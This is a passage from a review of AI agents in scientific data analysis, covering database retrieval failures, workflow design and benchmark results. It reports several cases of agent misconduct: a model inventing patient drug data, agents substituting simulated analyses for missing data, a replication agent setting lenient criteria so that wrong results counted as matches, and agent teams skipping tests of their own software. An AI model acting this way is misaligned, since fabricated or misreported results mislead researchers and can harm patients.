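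The audit is weak evidence of how often queries fail. Singh and colleagues chose cases where they suspected a fault, so 91 out of 198 mainly measures how often their suspicions were right. They say in one place that they selected the 15 resources at random, and in another that they chose them for their suspected faults. Some of the fault locations are also doubtful. For instance, they list EMDB's limit under the wrapper but describe it as a limit of the API.

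A stronger model would probably have made fewer interpretation errors, but it could not have recovered a field that the wrapper had removed. The developers update the toolkit often, so some of the faults may no longer exist (pepy.tech's *tooluniverse* page lists a new version from 3 December 2026).

A well-designed interface can do much better. In *SANE Schema-aware Natural-language Evaluation of Biological Data* (2026), a system built for one kind of biological database answered 97.2% of 572 test queries correctly. The queries came from the database's own experimental designs, so they probably contained few of the mismatches the auditors were looking for.

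### When the database changes

The same query may return different results over time. NewReleases' *github mims-harvard/ToolUniverse v1.3.1* records that the developers had to adapt their tools when Open Targets, a drug discovery database, switched to another set of disease identifiers. Singh and colleagues found that InterPro's API does not include the version of the matching software that produced a result, which makes it harder to explain why two searches give different results.

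Documentation can also lag behind the code. *CASCADE* (2025) warns that outdated examples for the Materials Project, a database of computed material properties, may confuse agents that learn from them.

### Checking that a retrieval is complete

The simplest and most useful check is to compare the number of distinct records retrieved, *n*, with the total number of matches the API reports, *N*. The retrieval is complete only if *n* = *N*. In the example at the start, *n*/*N* = 1,000/10,000, or 10%. The wrapper should request every page and remove duplicates before making the comparison. If the API gives no total, a result of exactly 1,000 records is suspicious.

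As with large instrument files, the tool can return a link to the complete dataset so that the model doesn't have to read all 10,000 records. *Extending ResourceLink* (2025) recommends sending a short preview and the true total with the link. The total has to come from a query with the same filters as the preview. *Catalyst-Agent* (2026) does something similar for crystal structures, giving the software full records and the model a compact summary. It also queries two databases in case one fails, which is sensible as long as the result shows which of them responded.

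A complete set of records may still lack a field, so the wrapper should check for the fields that the analysis needs. It should also distinguish an absence of data from a failure to obtain them. ClinicalTrials.gov shows on its website when a trial has posted no results, but the auditors found that the wrapper returned only an empty list marked as a success. A model may fill such a gap itself. In *EHR-MCP* (2025), a test on hospital records with GPT-4-era models, a model that could not obtain a patient's antibiotic data reported that the patient had received two drugs, which it had taken from examples in the prompt. A short list of explicit statuses would make this less likely:

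| Status | Meaning | What the agent can report |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | *n* = *N*, with all the required fields | The result |
| Partial | *n* is smaller than *N*, or a field is missing | The result, with its coverage |
| None | A valid query matched nothing | No matching records in this version of the database |
| Not available | The tool could not obtain the data | Unknown |
| Not understood | The API did not recognise a term or filter | Nothing until someone corrects the query |

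The last status is hard to assign when an API ignores bad filters without returning an error. Li and colleagues reran the query without the filter. If the number of results stays the same, the API may have ignored the filter, although the filter might also match everything. Listing the accepted terms in the tool's schema is better because it prevents the problem. When the team did this, the filter that had failed in 88 of 88 attempts failed in 0 of 89.

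The wrapper should save the exact query, its default settings, the date, both counts and the versions of the database and the wrapper. If a later run gives a different answer, a researcher can see whether the data or the request changed. Regular tests against the live databases also help. ToolUniverse added a weekly one, according to NewReleases' *github mims-harvard/ToolUniverse v1.2.4*. However, such a test will find a missing field only if it was written to check for that field.

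Warnings work best inside the result. When Zhao and colleagues added a note to the result saying that other records might match, the newest models went ahead with the irreversible action in fewer than 15% of runs, compared with 38% to 81% when only the tool's description mentioned the limit. The note made little difference to older models. The wording also seems to matter. In *TurnCost* (2026), coding agents narrowed their search after 76.9% of the cut-off notices that suggested how to proceed, and after 44.0% of those that did not. For a scientific count, the notice should explain how to get the remaining records, because a narrower search would answer a different question.

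A general instruction to be careful is unlikely to help an agent catch silent errors. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) gave six models tools that sometimes failed. The models reported a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error, but in only 58.8% of trials where the tool returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong. Adding an instruction to check every result did not improve detection.

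Singh and colleagues noticed the same difference in their audit, where the agent usually told the user about a refused login but often didn't mention that a list had been shortened. They want known limits to stay attached to the data through to the final output, but they have not tested a system that does this. Ordinary code could add the coverage to every report, for example "based on 1,000 of 10,000 matching records, oldest first", so that the warning appears even if the model omits it.

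## How are the analysis steps chained together?

Developers make three main choices about how the analysis proceeds after an agent has retrieved its data. The first is whether the agent writes its own analysis code or calls routines that somebody has already checked. The second is whether a program fixes the order of the steps or the model chooses it. The third is whether one agent does everything or several divide the work. Many systems mix these options.

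### Fresh code or validated routines

In the photoluminescence test described earlier, the assistants that wrote their own code changed the method from run to run, unlike the fixed routine. Building a validated routine takes some effort. Adamidis and colleagues needed at most three half-hour interviews per workflow and about an hour to write the first version of a tool. Most of the remaining effort went into validation, in which the researcher ran the tool on real data and reported where it departed from her method. The whole process took about a day for a simpler microscopy tool with eight functions.

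A fixed workflow is worth the effort for an analysis that a laboratory runs every week. When the researcher has not yet settled on a procedure, fresh code is the better choice, though it may save less time than it seems to. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) argues that the slow part of the job is shifting from writing code to verifying it. If the agent writes new code the following week, somebody has to check that code too.

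A fixed routine also repeats one researcher's choices every time it runs. Adamidis and colleagues refitted their data with a different peak shape and spectral window and got an exponent of 1.036 instead of 1.025, a difference well within the fit's uncertainty of ±0.027. The choice of method made little difference for this dataset, but it could matter for another.

Some systems let agents write tools and save them for reuse. In *El Agente Forjador* (2026), a system for quantum simulation, agents write standalone Python functions, and a software library checks the type of every input and output. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) describes a system in which a new tool must pass automatic checks and a review by a second language model before later analyses can use it. In a benchmark, the reviewer caught 46 of the 47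 defects that got past the automatic checks, but it also rejected 40 of 69 controls that had no defect. Rejecting so many sound tools is a drawback, but a faulty tool that is accepted can affect every later analysis that calls it.

### Who decides the next step?

*EAA* (Du, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes Experiment Automation Agents, a harness for X-ray microscopy at the Advanced Photon Source. The harness can run a task in three ways, which differ in how much the model controls.

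| Workflow | What sets the order | What the model does | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic-driven | A Python program | Answers narrow questions, such as whether two images show the same feature | The program handles only situations its author foresaw |
| Hybrid | The model, with some routines running automatically | Chooses tools and settings, and receives the routines' results | Developers must decide in advance which routines to automate |
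| Agent-driven | The model | Chooses every call until it signals that it has finished | It may skip a step or take steps in an unhelpful order |

The group used the hybrid workflow to focus a zone plate, a patterned disc that focuses X-rays much as a lens focuses light. The agent, running on GPT-5, had to find the position along the beam that gave the sharpest image of a test pattern. Each round went as follows:

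1. The agent calls a tool that scans along a short path across a thin chromium line. The tool fits a Gaussian peak to the signal and reports its full width at half maximum, FWHM = 2√(2 ln 2) *σ* ≈ 2.35*σ*, where *σ* is the peak's standard deviation. A narrower peak means a sharper image.
2. The agent moves the zone plate, which also shifts the view sideways.
3. The agent takes a new two-dimensional image.
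4. The program asks the model whether the new image overlaps the previous one. If it does, ordinary code calculates the shift between them. If it doesn't, a sub-agent moves and zooms the view until it finds the old region again.
5. The program sends the shift to the main agent, which corrects the coordinates of the next scan so that it crosses the same chromium line.

The agent cannot skip the alignment in step 4, because the program starts it whenever a new image arrives. Without the alignment, the agent might scan a different feature and mistake the difference in width for a change in focus.

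EAA enforces the order of the agent's own calls less strictly. If the agent departs from the expected sequence, the program sends a warning, which the agent may ignore. This happened at the first position, where the agent repeated the scan because the image was so blurred that the scan showed no clear peak. A rigid sequence would have blocked this sensible decision, but an agent can also ignore a warning it should follow.

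The agent started at −200 mm and moved in 2 mm steps until the peak widened again at −192 mm. It then searched between −194 and −192 mm, and chose −193.5 mm after finding a wider peak at −193.7 mm. It visited eight positions in all. The coarse readings allowed a best focus anywhere between −196 and −192 mm, so the agent searched only half of the possible range, though the finer readings supported that choice. The width measurement is noisy and this was a single run, so the exact position is less certain than the general method.

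The model had more freedom in two further demonstrations. It had to find a wheel-shaped pattern called a Siemens star on a sample, and did so in eight images. The pattern's centre was already visible in the seventh image, and a person could have read its coordinates from the axes and centred the pattern in one move.

In the other demonstration, a user asked for three scans of one feature, with steps of 1, 0.5 and 0.2 micrometres and no more than 200 points in either direction. The agent had planned a field 120 micrometres wide, which would have exceeded that limit at the two finer steps. It therefore shrank the field for those scans, to at most 40 micrometres at the finest step. This is reasonable when a user is watching, but in an unattended chain, the next step might process all three images as if they covered the same area.

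Du and colleagues give no success rate for any of these tasks. The focusing example is still a good argument for the hybrid workflow, because the code handled the step that must never be missed and the model dealt with an unexpected blur.

### PEAR and the validated script

Some analyses always follow the same order and differ only in their settings. One example is ptychography, which reconstructs a very sharp image from diffraction patterns that a detector records as a beam scans the sample. The quality of the image depends on many settings. *PEAR* (Yin, Shi and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that turns a researcher's answers into a script for this reconstruction.

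PEAR gives each stage to a separate agent. One writes the questions, another puts them to the user, a third collects the answers into a list of settings and checks them, and a fourth asks the user to confirm or correct the list. The last agent copies the confirmed values into an example script, with instructions not to add any code. At the lowest level of automation, users choose all the settings themselves. At higher levels, PEAR recommends settings and, higher still, judges image quality.

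In a log from a real dataset on tin selenide, the user approved a list of 28 settings after 23 seconds. One setting, a smoothing coefficient of zero, had appeared in neither the user's answers nor PEAR's recommendations. PEAR instructs the model to use a default value for any setting the conversation has not covered. This saves time, but the list does not distinguish defaults from values the user supplied. Labelling the defaults would be an easy improvement.

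The group also tested PEAR on 100 invented problems, with GPT-4 playing the user. They counted scripts that ran with wrong values separately from scripts that crashed, which is useful because only a crash is obvious. The chain of agents did much better than a single agent with one long prompt, and came close to 100% with some models. However, only the chain included a confirmation step, in which the simulated user compared the settings with the true values, which real users don't have, and corrected any differences. The chain's advantage may come partly from this extra check.

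PEAR remains in use. In their September 2026 guidance for the facility, Du and colleagues recommend it for work that involves only ptychography.

### How do data pass between steps?

Like data from the instrument, images and arrays can pass between steps as file paths that the next step's code can load. EAA's image tool also keeps the latest image in memory, so the alignment code can compare two images without passing their pixels through the model.

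Small values need the same care. In the protein measurement from the first section, the calculation should receive identifiers for the plate file and the layout sheet, because the absorbance does not include the dilution factor.

A similar loss occurred in *AutoLabs* (Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues, 2026), which turns written requests into instructions for a laboratory robot. Its agents had a function that calculates a solution's molar concentration from its name. The request was for 28% ammonia, but the agent passed only "ammonia", so the calculation used the wrong concentration. Ready-made code does not help if the model gives it the wrong input. A separate, compulsory field for the percentage would have exposed the omission. Typed operations, which a later section covers, apply this idea to whole analysis chains.

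### Skill files

Agents often need instructions that are too long for a tool's description. These go in a skill file, which the harness can load when a task requires it. Adamidis and colleagues give an example for measuring regular patterns in electron-microscope images. The file has the model read the magnification from the image, identify the uploaded file, decide whether the user wants pattern spacing, particle sizes or both, and call the tool with the exact parameter names. If the model writes "magnification" instead of "mag_label", the tool rejects the call.

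They write the skill file last, after validating the tool and observing where the model makes wrong choices. The file also includes instructions for handling tool failures, because a model that improvises around an error may produce a plausible but incorrect result. They consider a bad skill file worse than none because it can lead the model to the wrong tool, but they did not measure this.

The facility guidance recommends one skill for each procedure that an experienced scientist would describe as a single job, such as focusing a zone plate. Moving a motor is too small for a skill and should remain a tool. The model's context window holds only each skill's name and one-line description until the full text is needed, so a laboratory can have hundreds of skills without filling it. Steps that must always happen, such as the alignment in EAA, belong in code, as do safety limits.

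### What a compressed history leaves out

When the record of a long session becomes too large or too expensive to send to the model at every turn, the harness can replace it with something shorter. Du and colleagues describe a system that finds promising regions of a sample to scan at the Bionanoprobe, another X-ray instrument at the facility. Its six separate model jobs share a compact record of the experiment's purpose, the current settings, the scans already processed and selected feedback. Each job receives only the last ten events, each cut to a few hundred characters.

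Suppose a scientist says early in the session that one edge of the sample is damaged. Every later job will receive this remark if the system stores it as part of the experiment's purpose. But if the system stores it as an ordinary event, jobs will stop receiving it after ten more events, and the system may start recommending scans of the damaged edge. The compact record does make it easy to restart after a crash, because it shows which scans are finished.

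A summary can also make evidence look stronger than it is. If three agents repeat an explanation taken from one logbook entry, a reader may think there are three independent sources. Du and colleagues therefore want every summary and handoff to keep the source identifiers. They would also pass on the goal, constraints, procedure versions and open questions.

Keeping the whole conversation also has a drawback. In *Inside AutoLabs* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026), Panapitiya said that the model tended to lose track of its original instructions as a conversation grew longer. The AutoLabs team therefore replaced their single agent with several, each starting from its own instructions.

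### One agent or several?

AutoLabs plans experiments rather than analysing their results, but its developers compared the parts of its chain in unusual detail. A supervisor agent passes work to five others, which clarify the request, calculate quantities, assign chemicals to vials, plan the heating and stirring, and write out the final steps. A largely rule-based program then converts these steps into a file for the Big Kahuna robot.

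The group tested 20 configurations, with ten runs each, on five experiments of increasing difficulty. They varied the number of agents, the calculation tools, the self-checks and the model. GPT-4o answered directly, while o3-mini reasoned through a problem first. One score, F1, measured how well the steps matched an expert's procedure, with 1 as a perfect match. The other measured errors in the amount of each chemical in each vial:

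nRMSE = √[mean of (*x*<sub>agent</sub> − *x*<sub>expert</sub>)²] / (largest *x*<sub>expert</sub> − smallest *x*<sub>expert</sub>)

| Component | Effect on chemical amounts | Effect on procedure steps |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model | Error fell by 75% with one agent and 83% with several | Smaller gains |
| Several agents | Lowest error, about 0.03, in the best configuration | Highest F1, about 0.87, came from a single agent |
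| Self-check against a list of known mistakes | Less effective than an open-ended review | Better match with the expert |
| Open-ended self-review | Error fell by 37% in one group and more than 50% in the others | Worse match, mainly from unnecessary extra water additions |
| Calculation tools | Helped in two experiments, harmed one | Not the main purpose |

Reasoning helped most. One experiment called for ethylene carbonate, supplied as a 1% solution. A 500-microlitre vial at 0.2% needs 1 microlitre of ethylene carbonate, or 100 microlitres of the solution. GPT-4o treated the solution as pure, which here would give a hundredth of the correct amount. This is the same kind of mistake as forgetting the dilution in the protein assay.

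Both models are old by late-2026 standards, and a laboratory would now be unlikely to choose a non-reasoning model. The results for the other components are harder to interpret. The open-ended review always used o3-mini, even when the other agents used GPT-4o, so some of its benefit probably came from the better model. When all the agents used o3-mini, they rarely called the calculation tools. With reasoning, tools and the checklist in place, a team of agents did best on amounts but a single agent did best on steps, so the results only weakly support using a team.

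An experiment can fail even when the plan is good. PNNL's *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* (2026) reports that AutoLabs translated all five requests into steps for the robot, but according to Rock-Torcivia the robot fully executed only two. Working with an expert improved most of the plans, though the expert overlooked some errors, including missing stirring commands.

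Using a team of agents can also limit what each agent is able to do. APEXA, which analyses X-ray diffraction data at the Advanced Photon Source, uses ordinary code to send each request to one of five specialist agents. Each agent has only the tools for its job, so the one that moves motors cannot overwrite files. VISION-CC, discussed in a later section, is another team of agents for X-ray work.

Dividing the work can also leave nobody responsible for the final result. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers. In one task, they had to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, because catching 95% meant treating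 at least 27 of the 28 sepsis patients among the 100 test cases, which alone would bring the average to $1,445. The researchers wanted to see which goal the agents would sacrifice.

Using a stronger model does not reliably narrow the performance gap between a team of agents and a single agent. With Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest of the five models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' software than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

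The teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished sepsis software on real data, to notice that it missed patients, and to try to fix it after noticing. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the average difference between the two, although the link was weaker in the news task. Group chats and reviews by other agents did not reliably help. Naming one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the software, helped with most models. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with written safety requirements.

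Srinivasan and colleagues studied software and consulting tasks, not laboratory work, and used only Claude models. Their agents also had to choose between safety and cost, whereas a protein concentration has a correct value. Their finding about testing is the most likely to apply to a laboratory. One agent might read the plate layout correctly, another fit the standard curve and a third write the report, without any of them checking that the dilution factor reached the final calculation. A laboratory that uses a team of agents could make one responsible for running the whole chain on real data and let it correct any step.

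## How often do agents get a scientific analysis right?

The best agents get about half of the required results right on the longest current tests of scientific data analysis, and about four in five right on narrower questions with a single answer. These figures come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a marking scheme, and they go out of date quickly. The 2025 results on AFMBench, the microscope tasks mentioned earlier, are already outdated.

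### Whole studies and single questions in biology

*BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 20 tasks built from published biology studies. Each agent received the research question, the raw data and a description of the methods to use, but not the results. It had to produce at least four files per study, such as a table of genes whose activity differed between two conditions. All 13 models ran in the same simple harness, built with the Inspect toolkit, and had up to 24 hours per task.

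A program compared each file with the published version. For a table of gene activity, the score was

score = *F*<sub>rows</sub> × *F*<sub>columns</sub> × *C*

The two *F* terms fall below 1 if genes or samples are missing or extra. *C* measures how closely the numbers agree, and is stricter than an ordinary correlation. If an agent did not account for a tenfold dilution in a table of protein concentrations, its values would correlate perfectly with the right ones, but *C* would be below 0.2. A file passes if it scores at least 0.8, so one with terms of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.90 just passes at 0.81. The team chose this threshold because files that biologists rated as keeping the original meaning scored 0.80 on average. Some acceptable files must therefore score lower and fail.

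GPT-5.6 Sol came first in August 2026, with 48% of its files passing. Edison Scientific's *BixBench3* (2026), the leaderboard for the same test, has since added Gemini 4 Argon at 52.3% (16 October), Claude Opus 5.5 at 50.2% (30 September) and GPT-6 Astra at 49.2% (21 September). The August results come from one run per task, so differences of one or two points mean little.

The models did worst on large datasets, averaging 10% on tasks with more than 100 gigabytes of raw data, compared with 37% on those with less than 50. Files more than two steps from the raw data also passed less often (24%) than those one step away (30%) or two steps away (44%).

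Scores are higher on BioMysteryBench, which has shorter tasks. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude’s bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) describes 99 questions about facts that scientists had established independently of the analysis, such as which gene the experimenters had switched off. The agent chooses its own method and is graded only on its final answer. Vals AI's *BioMysteryBench* (2026), dated 5 November, puts Claude Sonnet 5.5 first at 81.1%, followed by GPT-6.1 Sol at 79.6%. Both models ran in the Terminus 2 harness, and each score is the average of three runs.

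Agents have also improved greatly on the original BixBench, which has 205 questions. *Skill-Augmented Frontier Agents Nearly Saturate BixBench-Verified-50* puts the first published scores at about 17% to 21%. In the *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (September 2026), the developers report a score of 82.4% for their own agent system.

### SciWorkBench

In *SciWorkBench*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested agents in November on 98 tasks from biology, chemistry, materials science and physics, chosen from 647 candidates. The tasks use data from published papers or researchers' own projects. The prompt explains the scientific problem, and the agent chooses the method. The agent has the necessary software but no internet access.

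Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol came first with 57.38 points out of 100, followed by Claude Code with Opus 5 at 57.31 and Claude Code with Qwen3.8-Max at 49.43. These are average marks, not the percentage of analyses each agent got right. In one task, the agent had to decide which of five explanations best accounted for differences in the durability of ruthenium oxide catalysts. The marking scheme gave 20 points for checking the data, 30 for calculations and 25 for comparing the explanations. Only 5 of those 25 were for choosing the right explanation, so an agent could reach the wrong conclusion and still get a high mark.

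Experts wrote the marking schemes, and Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, the top-ranked system, applied them. The team removed model names from the work, but the system was still marking its own answers along with those of the other systems. Its lead of 0.07 points would be too small to be meaningful even with an independent marker.

Zhang and colleagues found that when agents failed, they often had the relevant scientific knowledge but followed the wrong procedure. In magnetic hysteresis, a material's magnetisation depends on whether the applied field is rising or falling, but some agents analysed the data without separating the two directions. In a study of microbial proteins, an agent found that the raw mass-spectrometry files were missing and built a simulated analysis from other tables.

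Agents also had trouble combining image recognition with measurement. To measure nanoparticles, an agent has to recognise the particles in an image and then measure them from the pixels. Some agents estimated the sizes from the image's appearance without measuring, while others relied on brightness alone and counted background structures as particles.

In the remaining pattern, agents failed to go back and correct an earlier step. One agent tested whether a quantum simulation was accurate enough by changing its numerical settings. Several changes gave almost identical answers, which suggested that the settings had no effect, but the agent had checked only that the runs finished. Other agents kept refining a crystal structure that made no chemical sense. These are selected examples, so they do not show how common each pattern is.

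### Which errors fade as models improve?

In *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?* (July 2026), Shi, Ren and colleagues asked 15 models questions about scientific datasets and counted their errors by type. The questions ranged from simple descriptions to predictions and explanations of mechanisms. Most of the data were synthetic, so the team could calculate the right answers from the equations that generated the data. The models answered direct prompts rather than working as agents in a harness. GPT-5.4 had the highest score on open-ended questions, 58.3%, but its results ranged from 94.8% for descriptions to 34.5% for predictions.

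For each wrong answer, the team recorded the first error in the model's reasoning. The table lists the five types of error, with examples of how each might affect the protein measurement.

| Error type | What goes wrong | Example with a protein plate | In stronger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The model misunderstands the question | It averages all the samples when the user asked about one | Fades |
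| Variable | It picks the wrong data | It reads absorbance at the wrong wavelength | Fades |
| Function | It picks the wrong method or misapplies the right one | It fits a straight line to standards that follow a curve | Persists |
| Relationship | It misjudges how variables are connected | It mistakes a drift across the plate for an effect of treatment | Persists |
| Conclusion | It claims something the analysis does not support | It reports a difference smaller than the measurement error | Persists |

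Two older Llama models often had variable-error rates above 30%. GPT-5.4 made mostly function errors, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made fewer of those but more relationship errors. The team counted only the first error, so a model that picks the right column gets further and has more opportunities to go wrong later. The results therefore do not mean that stronger models are worse at the later steps. An agent that can run and test its code might avoid some function errors.

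### Particle physics and replicated papers

Agents have also completed long analyses successfully. In *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* (March 2026, revised June), Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues gave Claude Code with Opus 4.8 a short description of each measurement they wanted. They also gave it archived data and simulations from two particle-collider experiments, ALEPH and CMS, and a written guide to the field's methods and conventions. For ALEPH, the agent could search earlier papers. It chose how to select events, estimate backgrounds and calculate uncertainties, and other agents reviewed each stage. A person had to approve the analysis before the agent could see the full result.

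The team compared nine of the agent's numbers with published values, using

pull = (agent's value − published value) / √(*σ*<sub>agent</sub>² + *σ*<sub>published</sub>²)

where each *σ* is an uncertainty. Eight of the nine had a pull between −2 and 2. The exception was the width of the Z boson, with a pull of −3.4, because the agent had not fully corrected for events lost at some collision energies.

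A small pull can simply reflect a large uncertainty. The agent measured how often the Higgs boson decays into tau particles, relative to the theoretical prediction, and got 1.20 ± 1.13. The published value is 1.01 ± 0.41, so the difference is 0.19, the combined uncertainty is 1.20, and the pull is about 0.16. However, the agent's first answer, 0.34 ± 1.20, depended on an arbitrary assumption about one of the backgrounds. The agent later replaced that assumption with a direct measurement. The first answer has a pull of about −0.5 and would also have passed, so comparing it with the published value could not have revealed the problem.

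Another analysis measured a pattern in sprays of particles that nobody had measured in electron–positron collisions before. Moreno and colleagues call the result a candidate for others to verify, because there is no published value to compare it with. They ran each analysis once and note that the agent often identified a weakness in its work without fixing it.

In *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (July 2026), Hans and Bilionis had Codex with GPT-5.4 replicate four papers, three times each. The agent received each paper's text, figures and tables, along with the data and plenty of computing power, but not the original code. It had to list the paper's claims, rebuild the method and record its evidence. A program checked those records before a claim could count as matched.

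All 158 claims on the agent's lists were eventually counted as matches, but the agent had set the criteria itself. Hans and Bilionis therefore checked 13 of the numbers against fixed limits, most of which came from the accuracy reported in the papers. Across three runs, 37 of 39 results were within the limits. The other two had errors of 4.8% against a limit of 1%, and 16.4% against a limit of 10%. Both had counted as matches under the agent's criteria.

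The agent could also see the published results and redo its work if its own results looked wrong. A laboratory measuring a new sample has no published results to compare against.

### Why do the scores differ?

An agent's score can depend on the question format. On questions about mechanisms, GPT-5.4 scored 47% when it had to write the answer and 83% when Shi and colleagues offered four options. Guessing accounts for some of the gap, since choosing at random would score 25%. On questions about finding patterns, however, the same model did better without options. Ambiguous questions can also lower scores. Agents did much better on a 50-question version of BixBench after curators removed or rewrote unclear questions, although these agents were also newer.

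BixBench3 specifies the methods, so it tests only whether an agent can carry out a given plan. SciWorkBench leaves more of the planning to the agent. Both supply the main data, so their scores mostly don't reflect the missing records and dropped fields that can affect a database query.

An agent with a 20% chance of solving a problem on each try has about a 67% chance of solving it at least once in five independent tries (1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.67). Anthropic gave its models five tries at each BioMysteryBench question and reported the average. On questions that at least one human expert had solved, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 77.4%. Of those it solved at all, it solved 86% at least four times out of five. On questions that no expert had solved, it averaged 23.5%, and 44% of its successes were on questions it solved only once or twice. Claude Mythos Preview produced this breakdown, and Anthropic's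 researchers judged it sound.

**Harness.** Zhang and colleagues ran four models in both Claude Code and Codex:

| Model | Score in Claude Code | Score in Codex |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 46.97 | 32.85 |
| Kimi K3 | 47.42 | 40.82 |
| Seed2.1 Pro | 32.04 | 37.63 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22.12 | 37.59 |

Neither harness is better for every model, so a model's score is incomplete unless the harness is also reported. *BIABench* (2026), a test of microscope-image analysis, cites a similar result from biomedical data analysis, where the choice of harness affected scores more than a new generation of models did.

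Claude Opus 5 ranked seventh in the August results for BixBench3, partly because it changed required column names and made other format errors on three tasks. Without those tasks, it would have ranked second. A person might not mind a renamed column, but it could make the next program in an analysis chain fail.

### What an average leaves out

Most laboratories run a few kinds of analysis many times, so they need to know how an agent does on each of those, which an average score doesn't show. An agent that averages 80% could get each of five analyses right 80% of the time, in which case repeating the work would expose many of the errors because the answers would differ. It could also always get four right and the fifth wrong. Repeating the fifth analysis might not reveal the error, because the agent could give the same wrong answer every time. Opus 4.6's results on the easier BioMysteryBench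 questions were closer to this second pattern, since it usually solved a question almost every time or not at all.

Models with similar averages can also be good at different things. GLM 5.2 and GPT-5.5 had averages only about three points apart on BixBench3, but on a task about gene regulation in fruit flies, GLM 5.2 scored 50% and GPT-5.5 scored 25%. In SciWorkBench, Claude Code with Opus 5 led in chemistry and materials science with 67.59 points, but in physics it scored 51.73, while Claude Code with Qwen3.8-Max scored 57.23.

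An average score also doesn't distinguish obvious failures from silent errors. BixBench3 counts both a missing file and a complete but badly wrong table as failures, but a researcher would immediately notice only the missing file. Vals AI found that models mostly gave their wrong answers on BioMysteryBench with confidence.

A laboratory can estimate an agent's error rate on its own work only by testing the exact model, harness and tools it plans to use on the kind of data it handles. Even then, a small test leaves a lot of uncertainty. If an agent gets 30 out of 30 independent, representative cases right, its true error rate could still be almost 10%, because an agent with that error rate would get all 30 right about one time in twenty.

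## How do wrong results pass without an error message?

A program stops with an error message when the computer cannot carry out an instruction, for example because a file is missing or a column of numbers contains a word. Choosing the wrong column, filter or formula does not usually stop it, because the computer can still carry out the instruction. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) gives examples from database work, such as a query that runs without an error but groups records by the wrong key, or one that selects patients by visit date instead of diagnosis date.

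An agent also removes the most visible errors as it works. When code crashes, the harness returns the error message to the model, which rewrites the code and tries again. By the time a researcher sees the result, most errors that produce a message are gone, but silent errors remain.

Liu, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *SCIRIGOR*, measured how often code that runs gives the right result. Their 100 test cases come from figures in published papers. Each agent received a question and the data, and had to deliver code, numerical results, a figure and a list of claims. A program compared these with the published analysis, allowing for approved alternative methods. GPT-5.5, at its highest effort setting, delivered working code in all 100 cases but scored 68.2% for the accuracy of its results. In 18% of cases it met the strictest standard, which required every claim to have correct support in both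 the calculations and the figure. Across ten sets of runs with various models and settings, 49.3% of the 718 analyses that ran successfully had wrong results.

Comparing the agent's claims with its tables hardly helps a reader spot wrong results. The claims agreed with the agent's own results in 91.8% of runs where the results were right and 91.0% of runs where they were wrong. Checking the figures helps slightly more, since they matched the results in 97.3% of the correct runs and 82.2% of the wrong ones.

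Most of the errors arose early. Of the 936 runs that missed the strictest standard, 48.2% first went wrong while selecting or transforming the data, and fewer than 10% first went wrong in the figure, the claims or the record of where they came from. *OmicsBench* (2026), a test of long bioinformatics analyses, also suggests that errors arise early. The most common failure in that test was submitting far too many or far too few results, which usually means a badly chosen filter.

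An agent can also transform only some of the values that need it. In one of Liu and colleagues' cases, on food-delivery work during extreme heat, the estimate and both of its confidence limits are on a logarithmic scale. Converting all three to percentages with 100(e<sup>*x*</sup> − 1) gives an increase of 18.0% with limits of 12.6% and 23.6%. An agent that converts only the estimate would report 18.0 with limits of about 0.12 and 0.21. The estimate would then lie outside its own confidence interval, but the code would run without an error message.

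### Two errors on a protein plate

In the protein measurement from the first section, an agent that doesn't correct for the tenfold dilution reports 100 micrograms per millilitre instead of 1,000. The standard curve and the sample's position on it are still correct. If every sample on the plate has the same dilution, the ratios between samples are correct too. Only someone who knows roughly what concentration to expect or compares the calculation with the layout sheet is likely to notice the error.

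The other error concerns the blank, the reading of 0.020 from a well with no protein. The sample's own well reads 0.420, and the standard curve is *A* = 0.020 + 0.0040*c*. Suppose the plate reader's software has already subtracted the blank from the samples before exporting the file, but the standard curve comes from uncorrected readings. The agent finds 0.400 in the file and subtracts 0.020 again when it uses the line:

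(0.420 − 0.020 − 0.020) / 0.0040 = 95 in the well, and 95 × 10 = 950 in the sample.

This is only 5% too low, so it could easily pass for normal variation between measurements. But the error is 5 micrograms per millilitre in every well, however much protein the well contains, so it can change the conclusion of a comparison between samples. A weak sample that reads 0.060 has 10 micrograms per millilitre in the well, but the agent would calculate 5. The first sample is 10 times as concentrated as the weak one, but the agent would report a ratio of 19.

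### The Moorfields eye data

Similar errors occurred in a real analysis of patient records from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. In *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a public dataset on 7,802 eyes with a form of macular degeneration. The disease damages central vision, and doctors treat it with repeated injections into the eye. The code and results of an earlier published study of the same data served as the reference.

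The 27 runs were split evenly among three tasks. In the first, the agent only proposed research questions. In the second, it wrote a plan for analysing three outcomes and carried it out. In the third, it carried out a plan that the researchers had written. Each task had three runs in an ordinary chat window, three in a coding tool and three in Cowork, a mode that gives the agent more freedom. Of the 18 runs that analysed data, 17 finished.

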